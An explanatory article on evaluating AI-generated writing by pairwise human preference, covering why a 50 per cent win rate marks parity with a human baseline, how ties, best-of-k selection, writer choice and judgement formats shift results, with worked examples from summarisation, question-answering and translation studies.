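# Judging generated text against human writing by preference: the 50 per cent baseline and what pairwise comparisons show

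## What a 50 per cent win rate against human text means

Pairwise preference evaluation measures how well a language model (an AI system that generates text) writes. A human judge reads two texts that answer the same prompt, one from the model and one from a human writer, and picks the better one. The model's win rate is roughly the share of comparisons it wins over many trials. The human texts, together with the people and conditions that produced them, form the human baseline. Researchers use the method for summaries, essays, reports and other open-ended writing, where nobody can draw up an answer key. They treat a win rate of 50 per cent as the human level.

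A 50 per cent win rate means that judges preferred the generated text in half of its comparisons with human text. This differs from getting half marks on an exam, which is usually a poor result, because preference comparisons have no answer key.

### Why open-ended writing has no top score

*PsycheMME* (2026) is a quiz for AI systems about social situations in videos. Five people each answered the same 300 questions to provide a human score. Of their 1,500 answers, 1,279 (85.27 per cent) matched the key, and individual scores ranged from 84.33 to 86.67 per cent. On this quiz, 70 per cent is below the human score, 95 per cent is above it, and 100 per cent is the maximum.

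Summaries of news articles have no equivalent of a 100 per cent score, because nobody has a procedure for recognising a summary that no one could improve. They also have no average human score until someone invents a scale for scoring them.

The best human performance would be hard to use as the yardstick instead, because it depends on how many people are asked. The best summary from a thousand people will probably be better than the best from ten, and it may be better still if the writers get a week instead of an hour. On a quiz, this improvement stops at full marks, but nobody knows where it stops for writing. Judges also have to choose the best text, and they will not all pick the same one.

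Judges can instead score each summary from 1 to 7, but a 7 means whatever the instructions make it mean. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that for subjective tasks such as role-playing, absolute quality scores are hard to define reliably, and comparing two responses gives a steadier signal. Pairwise comparison also has no "upper limit", as Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) put it in *GDPval*, because researchers can replace the human baseline with a stronger rival once models surpass it.

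Before preference comparisons became common, evaluators usually took the shortcut of treating a human text as the correct answer. ROUGE, the best-known measure of this type, scores a summary by the words and word sequences it shares with a human-written reference. *References Matter* (2025) includes a survey of recent summarisation papers, 79 per cent of which still used ROUGE.

In the same work, researchers tested whether overlap tracks quality. They took three datasets with several human summaries per document and scored each human summary against the others. If overlap tracked quality, competent people should score well, but on one common version of ROUGE they averaged 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100. Two people can both summarise an article well and share few phrases, so a low score may only mean that the writer chose different words. The ranking of the AI systems also often changed when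 the researchers swapped one human reference summary for another.

### Computing the win rate

A pairwise comparison drops the answer key and asks for a judgement of which text is better, sometimes with a tie allowed. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, give the standard formula:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

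They call a result of 0.5 parity.

*RARE* (2026) includes a small human study of AI-written video scripts. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which system had produced which, and each pair received three ratings. By majority vote, one system won 38 pairs and lost 13, and the other nine were ties or had no clear majority. Counting each of those nine as half a win, the winner's score is (38 + 4.5) / 60, or 70.8 per cent, and the loser's is (13 + 4.5) / 60, or 29.2 per cent. The two scores always add up to 100 per cent because each comparison is worth one point in total. The winner's preference margin, meaning its distance from 50, is 20.8 points. Both sides were AI systems, but the arithmetic is the same when one side is a person.

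The win rate measures how often a text is preferred but doesn't measure by how much. If an attentive judge compared them, a model whose summaries were always slightly better than the human ones would score 100 per cent, and so would a model whose summaries were always far better.

### Where the 50 per cent line comes from

Suppose that the model is taken out of the experiment and a second human writer, from the same pool as the first, takes its place. Both writers answer the same prompt. A coin toss decides whose text goes on the left, and the judge sees no names. Call the texts A and B, and let *a* be the probability that A wins, *b* the probability that B wins and *t* the probability of a tie, so that

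*a* + *b* + *t* = 1

Since both texts come from the same source, the labels A and B are arbitrary. Swapping them changes nothing about what the judge is likely to see, so *a* must equal *b*. With ties split, the expected win rate of A is then

*a* + *t*/2 = (*a* + *b* + *t*)/2 = 1/2

and the same goes for B.

Suppose judges call a tie in 20 per cent of comparisons and prefer each writer in 40 per cent. If a tie counts as half a win, each writer scores 50 per cent. If ties don't count as wins, each scores 40 per cent, and if they count as full wins, each scores 60 per cent, so a score calculated in either of those ways needs a different baseline.

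The derivation assumes little about the judge. A judge with excellent taste produces a 50 per cent win rate here, and so does one who always picks the longer text, because neither writer tends to write longer texts than the other. A judge biased towards one side of the screen also produces 50 per cent, provided that the order is random. Suppose the judge picks the left-hand text 60 per cent of the time when the two are evenly matched. If A were always on the left, it would win 60 per cent of the time. If A is on the left half the time, it wins ½ × 60 + ½ × 40 = 50 per cent of the time.

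A win rate of 50 per cent is the human level because it is what the human baseline would score against itself. A model would also score 50 per cent if judges chose between its texts and human texts just as they would between two sets of texts from the same human pool. When the win rate is clearly above or below 50 per cent, the judges are treating the two sources differently, as long as the following assumptions hold.

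- The model and the human writer answer the same prompt with the same material in front of them, and neither has seen the other's text.
- The order in which the judge sees the texts is random, or every pair appears in both orders.
- The judge is blinded, with nothing but the texts themselves to hint at who wrote which.
- Each tie counts as half a win for each side.
- Any rule for discarding or redoing texts applies to both sources. A researcher who regenerates the model's failures but keeps the feeble human texts has changed one of the sources.

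The 50 per cent baseline is also an expected value. Over 100 comparisons between two identical sources with no ties, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a win rate of 46 or 55 per cent would not be surprising.

Parity means a win rate of 50 per cent against a stated human baseline, under stated judges and instructions. A model can be at parity with hurried amateurs but well short of it with professionals, so the result depends on which writers the evaluators choose for comparison.

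A 50 per cent win rate does not prove that two texts are equally good, even though two identical sources must produce one. The blog post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* describes a New York Times quiz in which readers split 50/50 between an excerpt from Cormac McCarthy's novel *Blood Meridian* and a version by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. Claude worked from the excerpt, so the two texts were not independent. Readers would also split evenly if half of them loved McCarthy's prose and the other half couldn't stand it.

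A 50 per cent preference rate is different from a score of 50 per cent on an imitation test, where judges guess which text a human wrote and 50 means that they cannot tell. A model can beat human writers on preference while being easy to identify. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real users' answers from an online platform. They judged the AI's direct answers less human-like in 93.3 per cent of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4 per cent. Both questions appeared on the same screen, so one answer may have influenced the other, but priming alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

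### An early example: Reddit summaries in 2020

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a study from OpenAI, used the 50 per cent line to compare generated summaries with human-written ones. Its models are long obsolete, but its design is a clear template for later comparisons with human text.

People who write long posts on Reddit often add a one- or two-line summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Stiennon and colleagues used summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) as the human baseline. They measured the share of a model's summaries that hired labellers preferred to the poster's own.

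The supervised models learned to predict what the posters had written. The feedback models started as supervised models and were then trained further. Labellers compared pairs of summaries, a separate "reward model" learned to predict their choices, and the summariser learned to produce text that the reward model scored highly.

Judges preferred the summaries of a feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the posters' summaries 61 per cent of the time. The figure for a supervised model ten times its size was 43 per cent.

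By the symmetry argument, a model that imitated Reddit posters perfectly, with all their variety, would score 50, because its output would be one more draw from the same pool. The large supervised model had not quite reached that score. The comparison is a little loose, because the researchers had their models pick the most likely token at every step, which is not how one would sample a varied crowd of posters. The feedback model was trained to produce text the labellers would choose, so its training gave no particular reason to expect a score of 50.

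The larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did better still, but the feedback models had learned to write longer summaries than the posters did, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. To estimate the effect of length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the labellers' choices. Its inputs were which system wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference for summaries of equal length. This correction lowered the feedback models' win rates by about 5 points and left the 6.7-billion-parameter model at roughly 65 per cent, which implies about 70 before the correction. Length therefore accounted for about a quarter of that model's margin over 50 per cent. It is debatable whether to correct for length at all, as Stiennon and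 colleagues acknowledge, because deciding how much to say is part of writing a summary.

A win rate of 65 or 70 per cent doesn't show whether the posters' summaries were any good. To measure that, the researchers collected absolute ratings, in which labellers scored summaries from 1 to 7 instead of picking a winner. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model got a 7 for overall quality on 45 per cent of its summaries. The posters got a 7 on 23 per cent of theirs, and the supervised model of the same size, which was trained to imitate them, on 20 per cent. By the labellers' standard, then, more than three quarters of the human summaries could have been better. The posters wrote them quickly for other Reddit users, so it is not very surprising that a model trained for the task could beat them.

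ROUGE scores would not have shown most of this. For pairs of summaries from the researchers' supervised models, ROUGE matched the labellers' preference about 57 per cent of the time. For pairs from the feedback model, the match rate fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance level.

The headline result is open to objection because the judges came from the same pool of people whose choices had trained the model. A system tuned to please certain readers ought to please them, whereas the posters had no such chance to learn what the labellers liked. Stiennon and colleagues hired their labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and they describe no separate panel for the final evaluation.

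The labellers could and did reject text that had been tuned to a model of their own preferences. In a side experiment, the researchers optimised summaries more and more heavily against an earlier reward model. The summaries improved at first, but then the labellers started to dislike them, even though the reward model's predictions stayed high.

The researchers' other defence is that labellers usually agreed with them. On a subset of comparisons, labellers made the same choice as the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. With standard errors of 2 and 4 points, those figures are hard to tell apart. Both come from pairs of summaries by a small supervised model. On the comparisons behind the headline results, labellers and researchers agreed 73 per cent of the time. This is decent evidence that the labellers were not judging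 by standards of their own, which had been a problem in earlier work.

The 61 per cent is a sound measurement of what people prefer when they apply OpenAI's idea of a good summary, but it is weaker evidence of what people outside the project prefer. The researchers wrote the instructions, trained the labellers to agree with them and dismissed the poorest performers, so the high agreement is partly a result of that training and selection. To learn whether ordinary Reddit readers would make the same choices, the researchers would have needed judges who had taken no part in the training.

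## Choosing the human writers and texts to compare with

A model's win rate can depend on which human texts it is compared with. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tested one question-answering model against two sets of human answers. The model won 56 per cent of comparisons with one set and 69 per cent with the other.

### One model, two human baselines

WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that could use a text-only web browser. It issued commands to search, open links and save quotations, then wrote a paragraph-length answer citing what it had saved. Most of the questions it answered came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

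OpenAI paid contractors by the hour to answer such questions with the same browser. They usually had at least an undergraduate degree and took about 15 minutes per answer. OpenAI trained the model to imitate around 6,000 of their demonstrations, including their searches. It also trained a reward model on contractors' choices between pairs of generated answers. In the test, the strongest version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that the reward model scored highest.

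The two comparisons differed in more than the human text.

| | Paid demonstrators | Top-voted Reddit answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's win rate | 56% | 69% |
| Human writers | Contractors with criteria close to the judges' | Reddit users writing for the forum |
| Citations | In both answers | Stripped from the model's answers |
| Judges | Contractors who knew the full procedure | New contractors who did not |
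| Instructions | Long, with tools for checking each claim against its source | Short, covering accuracy, coherence and usefulness |

Nakano and colleagues deliberately changed the judges and the instructions. They worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real users care about, and that citations would reveal which answer was the model's, since Reddit answers rarely have any. Because of these changes, nobody can tell how much of the 13-point gap comes from the human text.

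The researchers trusted the comparison with demonstrators more than the one with Reddit answers. Both the model's and the demonstrators' answers came with references, so judges could check facts without being experts. The detailed criteria made it clearer why a judge preferred one answer. Blinding also worked better, because the model and the demonstrators wrote in similar styles, whereas Reddit answers looked different even without the citations. People also go to ELI5 for original, simplified explanations, but the researchers did not want to judge answers on those qualities, and many questions there get only a few low-effort replies.

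These are good reasons to treat 56 per cent as the better measure of how well the model researched and wrote with that browser. But this comparison shares a weakness with OpenAI's 2020 study of Reddit summaries. In both, the judges followed the procedure used to produce the reward model's training data. The demonstrators at least knew what the judges wanted, unlike the Reddit posters in the 2020 study.

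Nakano and colleagues did not expect imitation alone to take a model past 50 per cent, the score a perfect imitator would get, unless the model was less noisy than the people it copied. If each demonstrator makes occasional careless mistakes, a model that learns only the habits they share could beat them.

That probably didn't happen here. Judges preferred the selected answers to the same model's unselected ones 68 per cent of the time, but to the demonstrators' answers only 56 per cent of the time. The unselected answers, which came from imitation alone, were therefore probably a bit worse than the demonstrators'.

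### Stronger and weaker answers from the same forum

Even baselines drawn from top-voted Reddit answers can differ in strength. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) tested GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations from web pages. To make the comparison fair, its developers kept only ELI5 questions whose top answer contained a link, and dropped those with extremely long or trivially short human answers. On the remaining 121 questions, raters preferred GopherCite's answer to the human one 42.9 per cent of the time (90 per cent confidence interval ±7.4 points).

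The developers acknowledge that their filter left better human answers than ELI5 usually provides. They also warn against comparing their figure with WebGPT's, because the questions and raters were different. So 69 and 43 per cent cannot show which model was better, even though both figures come from comparisons with top-voted answers from the same forum.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to compare answers from Reddit. The experts preferred highly upvoted answers to less upvoted ones 62.4 per cent of the time. A model whose answers were just like the less upvoted ones would therefore score about 38 per cent against the highly upvoted answers and 50 per cent against the less upvoted ones.

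The experts also compared highly upvoted human answers with answers from a version of GPT-3, and chose the model's 61.8 per cent of the time on average. The results varied widely by field. One expert in law preferred the model in 9 of 10 comparisons, while three experts in history preferred it in only 11 of 45. The history questions were the longest and most complex, and the human answers to them averaged 356 words, more than in any other field.

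The average depends on how the fields are weighted. Xu and colleagues gave each field equal weight, so the only lawyer's 10 judgements counted as much as the historians' 45. If every judgement has equal weight instead, the model wins 78 of 145, or 53.8 per cent. Neither method is wrong, but a reader who sees only "62 per cent against human answers" will not guess that a different mix of topics could have put the model below 50 per cent.

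### Reference texts and commissioned texts

Many evaluations take their human texts from a dataset, which saves work because someone has already matched a text to each prompt. But the writers may have been writing for a different purpose. CNN/DailyMail and XSum, two popular datasets for news summarisation, reuse text published with the articles as summaries. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet points that accompanied each article on the news site. XSum uses the bold introduction to a BBC article and removes it from the text given to the summariser.

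In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers to rate these reference texts alongside summaries from ten language models and two older systems. The workers scored coherence and relevance from 1 to 5 and marked whether each summary was faithful to its article. Most of the AI systems did better than the references. On XSum, the workers marked only 37 per cent of the references as faithful, compared with 97 per cent of the summaries by Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

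BBC journalists probably didn't get their own stories wrong that often. An introduction can give a name or figure that the rest of the article never repeats, so the detail looks invented once the introduction is removed. The sentence worked as an introduction, but in a pairwise comparison a model could score far above 50 per cent against such references without being any better than a person who set out to write a summary.

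Zhang and colleagues therefore commissioned new summaries. They recruited six freelancers who had experience with blog posts, product descriptions and similar copy, and chose them through a trial round of five articles. The writers summarized 100 articles, 50 from each dataset, with three writers assigned to each article. Zhang and colleagues asked for summaries of about 50 words, written as if for a newsletter. Each summary took around 12 to 15 minutes and paid $4.

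The researchers wanted the model's summaries to be as long as the human ones, but Instruct Davinci kept exceeding its word limit. When they asked for 25 words, it wrote about 50. In the pairs that judges compared, the human summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's 52.0.

Crowd workers first rated a sample of the commissioned summaries on the original scales:

| Source of summary | Faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
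| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model's large lead over "human" summaries mostly disappeared when the human writers did the same task as the model. A blinded pairwise comparison also found no overall preference between the writers and the model. The judges, five newly recruited freelancers and one of the writers, each saw the same 100 pairs and could call a tie.

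The judges hardly agreed on which summaries were better. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.07 for overall preference. Carelessness is not a convincing explanation, because alpha was 0.32 when the same judges chose which summary contained more facts.

According to Zhang and colleagues, each judge consistently preferred one source or the other. The two were easy to tell apart in style. On average, the model copied runs of about 12 words from the article, while the writers copied runs of about two. The judge who had also written summaries paraphrased heavily but preferred the model's summaries 57 per cent of the time, so taste didn't always follow a person's own habits. That figure is weak evidence of a stable taste, though, because with 100 pairs, 57 is only about 1.4 standard errors from an even split.

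A panel can average 50 per cent even when its judges have opposite tastes. If three judges choose the model's text 65 per cent of the time and three choose it 35 per cent of the time, the average is 50. If a judge who shares the first group's taste then replaces one from the second group, the average rises to 55, even though the texts are the same.

A commissioned baseline that works with human judges may also not work with model judges. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, had four language models choose between human-written and generated responses, and all four strongly preferred the generated ones. They suspect the judges favoured the style of AI text. The human responses were more useful as background for a model judge comparing two other models. For the best judge, this raised agreement with people from 66.2 to 67.9 per cent.

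### Which people, and under what conditions

The choice of human writers depends on the claim the evaluation tests. To say that a model writes better than people in general, evaluators need a broad sample of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a sample for cognitive tests, made up of demographically representative adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Most of these adults have never drafted a legal memo, so a model that drafts better memos than they do may still be useless to a law firm. To test a claim about professional work, evaluators need people who do that work, such as the industry experts in GDPval.

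"Professional" can also describe writers with different kinds of experience. Zhang and colleagues' freelancers wrote for a living, but their background was in marketing copy and blogs, so parity with them does not establish parity with newspaper editors.

Pooling writers can also hide large differences between them. For example, three writers might each supply a third of the human texts. If the model beats the weakest writer every time and each of the other two 25 per cent of the time, its overall win rate is (100 + 25 + 25) / 3 = 50 per cent. It is then at parity with the pool, even though it loses three quarters of its comparisons with two of the three writers. Burnell and colleagues avoid this averaging by scoring each person separately and reporting the percentage of people that the system outperforms. The nearest equivalent for a preference evaluation is a separate win rate against each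 writer, which requires enough texts from each.

Time and pay can matter as much as talent. Zhang and colleagues paid writers $4 per summary, which comes to between $16 and $20 an hour at 12 to 15 minutes each, but a writer who rushed would have earned more per hour. OpenAI paid its demonstrators by the hour, so they had no such reason to hurry. The 28 trained fiction writers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. None of these arrangements represents the "human level" in general, but a quick $4 summary may be the right comparison if that is what a client would otherwise buy.

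A bonus might make the writers try harder. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of pay in studies of people making decisions with AI, distinguishes bonuses for performance, for completing the task and for luck. Performance bonuses are the most common, and they usually reward accuracy. Essays have no accuracy score, but evaluators could pay extra for each text that judges prefer. The writers would then have the same target as a model trained on preferences, and like the model, they might start writing to please the judges.

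Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. OpenAI came close to this with WebGPT. Its human demonstrators used a more comfortable version of the browser, but saw essentially the same information as the model and had nearly the same commands.

Human writers can now use AI, so evaluators have to decide whether to allow it and how to check. Texts from the web don't solve this problem, because recent ones may be partly AI-written and older ones may be in the model's training data. In 2023, Xu and colleagues could still avoid both risks by using questions posted from July to December 2021, just after their model's training data ended. For a current model, new texts written under some supervision are probably the safest choice.

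Finally, evaluators have to choose between one human text per prompt and several. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) uses a collection of about 303,000 stories from a Reddit forum where many users can answer the same prompt. It selects three prompts with many responses in order to show the range of human ideas. In a preference evaluation, extra texts keep one weak text from deciding the result for a prompt, and they let evaluators compare people with each other. They also cost more. At $4 each, three summaries of each of 100 articles cost $1,200, while one of each costs $400.

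### Parity with the best of several texts

When a prompt has several human texts, evaluators must also decide which one to compare with the model's text. If they choose at random, a model that writes as well as the human writers would be preferred 50 per cent of the time, but if they choose the best human text, that baseline falls below 50 per cent.

Suppose that a model and *k* people answer the same prompt, and that they write equally well, as if all *k* + 1 texts came from one pool. The judge can rank the texts consistently, with no ties. Since nothing separates the sources, each text has the same chance of being ranked first. The model beats the best human text only when its own text is first, so

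P(model beats the best of *k* human texts) = 1 / (*k* + 1)

A model that writes as well as the people it is compared with should win 50 per cent of the time against one human text. Against the best of several human texts, it should win 33.3 per cent of the time with two texts, 25 per cent with three and 9.1 per cent with ten. A model that wins 40 per cent of the time against the best of three is therefore doing better than the people, although a reader who assumed a 50 per cent baseline would conclude the opposite.

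Selecting the best of the model's texts has the opposite effect and raises the model's win rate. If the best of *m* model texts is compared with the best of *k* human texts, and all are of the same quality on average, the model's text wins with probability *m* / (*m* + *k*). WebGPT selected the best of 64 answers, which would win 64/65, or 98.5 per cent, of comparisons with a single text of the same quality. The selected answers in fact beat the model's own unselected answers only 68 per cent of the time. The reward model used for selection predicted judges' preferences imperfectly, and labellers agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time.

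The choice of the best human text is imperfect as well. Say that there are two human answers to each question and Reddit votes decide which one the model faces. An equally good model has a 1/3 chance of beating the better answer and a 2/3 chance of beating the worse one. If the votes pick the judge's favourite with probability *p*, the model's expected win rate is

*p* × 1/3 + (1 − *p*) × 2/3

In Xu and colleagues' study, experts agreed with the votes 62.4 per cent of the time. With *p* = 0.624, the parity line is 45.9 per cent, well above the 33.3 per cent that perfect selection would give. This figure is rough because it assumes that votes are wrong as often when one text is much better as when the two are close in quality.

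Measuring the baseline is safer than calculating it. If evaluators have four human texts per prompt, they can set one aside at random, choose the best of the other three by their usual method, and have judges compare it with the one set aside. A model that writes as well as these writers should win about as often as the texts set aside.

None of this applies if evaluators choose the best *writer* before the test and use whatever that person produces. A model as good as that writer would score 50 per cent. The right person is hard to find, though. Someone who comes top in a trial round probably had some luck, so the trial texts should stay out of the final comparison. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the top scorer in a human sample, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

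### What to report about the human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. It also asks for the testing conditions and any differences from the AI's test. Those requirements suit writing just as well, with some additions for preference comparisons:

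- **Writers:** how many there were, their relevant experience, how evaluators recruited them and whom they screened out.
- **Origin of the texts:** when people wrote them, and whether they wrote them for this evaluation or for something else.
- **Task:** the instructions, source material, length limit and tools (including AI) that the writers had, with every difference from what the model had.
- **Effort:** the time allowed, the time taken, the pay and any bonus.
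- **Selection:** the number of human texts and model attempts per prompt, how evaluators chose between them, and the win rate that an equally good model would get under those rules.
- **Breakdown:** the model's win rate for each writer and each type of prompt, with the number of comparisons behind it.

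## Choosing the question, the context and the response format

Evaluators decide how much of the human and model texts to show the judges, what to ask and which answers to allow. Any of these choices can change the winner. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators which of two English translations of Chinese news, one by a person and one by a machine, better conveyed the original meaning. The machine's win rate was 54.1 per cent for single sentences but 42.5 per cent for whole articles.

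### Four ways to record a judgement

Suppose a building manager needs to tell residents that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 a.m. to noon. Two writers each draft a notice:

- **A:** "The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 a.m. to noon. Please fill a jug beforehand."
- **B:** "Dear residents, maintenance work will interrupt your water supply on Tuesday. We are sorry for the inconvenience and thank you for your patience."

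A judge thinks both are decent and slightly prefers A, because B leaves out the hours.

| Format | The judge's answer | What is lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced choice | A | Whether the judge had a clear preference or nearly tossed a coin |
| Choice with a tie | A, or a tie if the difference seems too small to matter | The size of the difference |
| Graded preference | A is slightly better | Whether either notice is any good |
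| Separate ratings from 1 to 5 | A gets 4, B gets 4 | The preference for A |

A forced choice always produces a winner, but a judge who sees no difference has to guess. If the guesses split evenly, the expected win rate is the same as with a tie option. But judges vary widely in how often they call ties. When Läubli and colleagues had four translators compare 50 articles for accuracy, one called no ties and another called 15.

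A graded preference also records the strength of the choice, usually in five steps, which can change the conclusion. If a model's text is slightly better than the human text in 60 of 100 comparisons and much worse in the other 40, its win rate is 60 per cent. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, give the worse text one penalty point, or two if it is much worse. The human texts then get 60 penalty points and the model's get 80, so the human texts score better. But nobody has shown that being much worse matters exactly twice as much as being slightly worse, so it is safer to publish the number of answers at each step as well.

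Of these formats, only separate ratings can show whether the texts are good. They also let evaluators compare texts that no judge has seen together, which saves work when there are many systems. However, a coarse scale hides small preferences, as it did with the two notices. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judge might have given them 78 and 73, but it is hard to know whether a five-point difference is meaningful.

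### Why average ratings can favour the wrong writer

Researchers usually average ratings and declare the system with the highest average the best. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, asked when that average reflects what people prefer. They borrowed the economic idea of utility, which here means how highly a judge values a text. They treated a writer or model as a lottery, because a reader who asks for a text gets one of many possible texts, some better than others.

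Averaging ratings works if judges prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility and if their ratings measure utility faithfully. Ratings from 1 to 5 may not measure it faithfully. For example, a judge might privately value stories on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and round up to the next whole number when rating them. If two human stories are worth 2.9 each and two model stories are worth 2.1 and 3.1, the human average is 2.9 and the model average is 2.6. After rounding, the human stories get 3 and 3 while the model stories get 3 and 4, so the model has the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3.

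Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that this reversal happens whenever rounding favours the worse system by more than the true gap between the two. Under their assumptions, it can happen only if the true gap is less than one point. This limit offers little protection in a test of parity, where the two averages are likely to be close.

A continuous scale fixes the rounding, but people still use scales differently. Suppose three judges rate a human story and a model story from 0 to 100. Two prefer the human story, by 72 to 70 and 68 to 66, and the third prefers the model's by 90 to 30. The model's story has the higher average, 75.3 to 56.7, although two of the three judges preferred the human story. The average may be a fair summary if the third judge really cares that much more, but it is misleading if that judge just uses more of the scale. The ratings don't show which is true.

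Averages would be comparable if all judges agreed on the best and worst possible texts and gave those texts the same two scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think translation might meet this condition, because evaluators can show every judge a correct and an incorrect example. Stories can't meet it, because a story can be excellent in too many different ways.

Judges may also not care about expected utility. Expected utility theory requires that a preference between two systems stay the same when the same third source is mixed into both in equal proportion. But if the third source produces offensive text, both systems may become unusable and the preference disappears. Win rates have a related weakness, because a model can win more than half of its comparisons and still be the one people would rather avoid if its rare failures are catastrophic.

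Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking judges about the writers instead of the texts. In "system-level probabilistic assessment", each judge reads several texts from both sources and estimates the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that one source is the better writer. Evaluators average these estimates, and 50 per cent means indifference. Judges decide for themselves how much one terrible story should count against four good ones. The method still assumes that their estimates are unbiased and that the chances for the two writers add up to 100 per cent.

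Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested it with 90 crowd workers. Each worker read stories that a person and four sizes of GPT-3, from Ada (the smallest) to Davinci (the largest), had written for five prompts. The workers knew that some writers were AI systems but not which ones. They estimated the chances for five pairs of writers and then rated each writer's first story from 1 to 5. From earlier research, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each model to beat the next smaller one, the human stories to beat Ada's, and judges to have no preference between the human stories and Davinci's.

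| Comparison | Average estimated chance that the first is better | Difference in average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ada v human | 42.0%* | −0.82* |
| Babbage v Ada | 68.8%* | +0.64* |
| Curie v Babbage | 63.0%* | +0.32 |
| Davinci v Curie | 57.5%* | +0.24 |
| Human v Davinci | 54.4% | −0.39* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference at the 10 per cent level, after correcting for multiple comparisons. The new question produced all five expected results, while the ratings produced only two. The human stories also scored significantly lower than Davinci's in the ratings.

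The theoretical argument seems sound, but the experiment supports it less strongly than five against two suggests. Judges read five stories per writer for each estimate but only one for each rating, so some of the estimates' advantage may have come from the extra reading. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also assumed that the "correct" answer was indifference between human and Davinci stories because earlier judges could not tell the two apart, but people who cannot tell which text is human may still like one more. Human stories tended to be longer, and the researchers cut them to the length of the longest model story, which may have removed some endings. Judges may therefore have liked Davinci's stories more, as the ratings indicated.

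The 54.4 per cent is the judges' average confidence that the human was the better writer, not a win rate. Confidence can grow as people read more, even if the share of stories they prefer stays the same. In a similar experiment with images, judges generally became more certain as they saw more examples. The method is useful for deciding which writer to hire or which model to adopt, but evaluators still need pairwise choices to measure how often a model's text is preferred to a person's.

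### The same texts in different formats

Song and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because the same three professional translators judged each translation in every format. The researchers used news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German, and in each direction chose five pairs of sources whose translations an automatic metric scored as close in quality. In one format, the translators marked the errors in a single translation, which the researchers converted into a score. In another, the translators marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, they gave a preference on a five-level scale without marking errors.

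| | Errors, one translation at a time | Errors, side by side | Graded preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (alpha), English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Pairs with a significant difference (*p* < 0.05) | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
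| Human v GPT-4, English to German | *p* = 0.037 | *p* = 0.412 | *p* = 0.027 |

All three formats gave the same winner in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, which compared two online translation services, the winner changed when the translators gave preferences, but that difference was not significant.

The last row matters most for a human baseline. The human translation came out ahead of GPT-4's in every format, but only narrowly when translators marked errors side by side. With the same texts and judges, the choice of format could have determined whether a team reported a significant human lead or no detectable difference.

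Separate scores produced the fewest ties. Two translations often contain the same error, and a translator who sees them at different times may mark it in one and miss it in the other, which creates a false difference between their scores. In the Chinese-to-English pairs, the translators marked shared errors consistently 27 per cent of the time when they saw one translation at a time and 67.5 per cent when they saw both together. Evaluators who turn separate scores into wins and losses will therefore count some of these false differences as wins.

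Song and colleagues estimate that preferences without error marking cost about a third less than separate error marking, but these preferences barely improved agreement. The study's separate scores date from 2023 and its other judgements from 2024, which complicates the comparison because the translators may have changed in the meantime.

Raters can score texts one at a time or several side by side. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professionals marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored each translation from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on the screen. The translations came from one human translator and nine AI systems.

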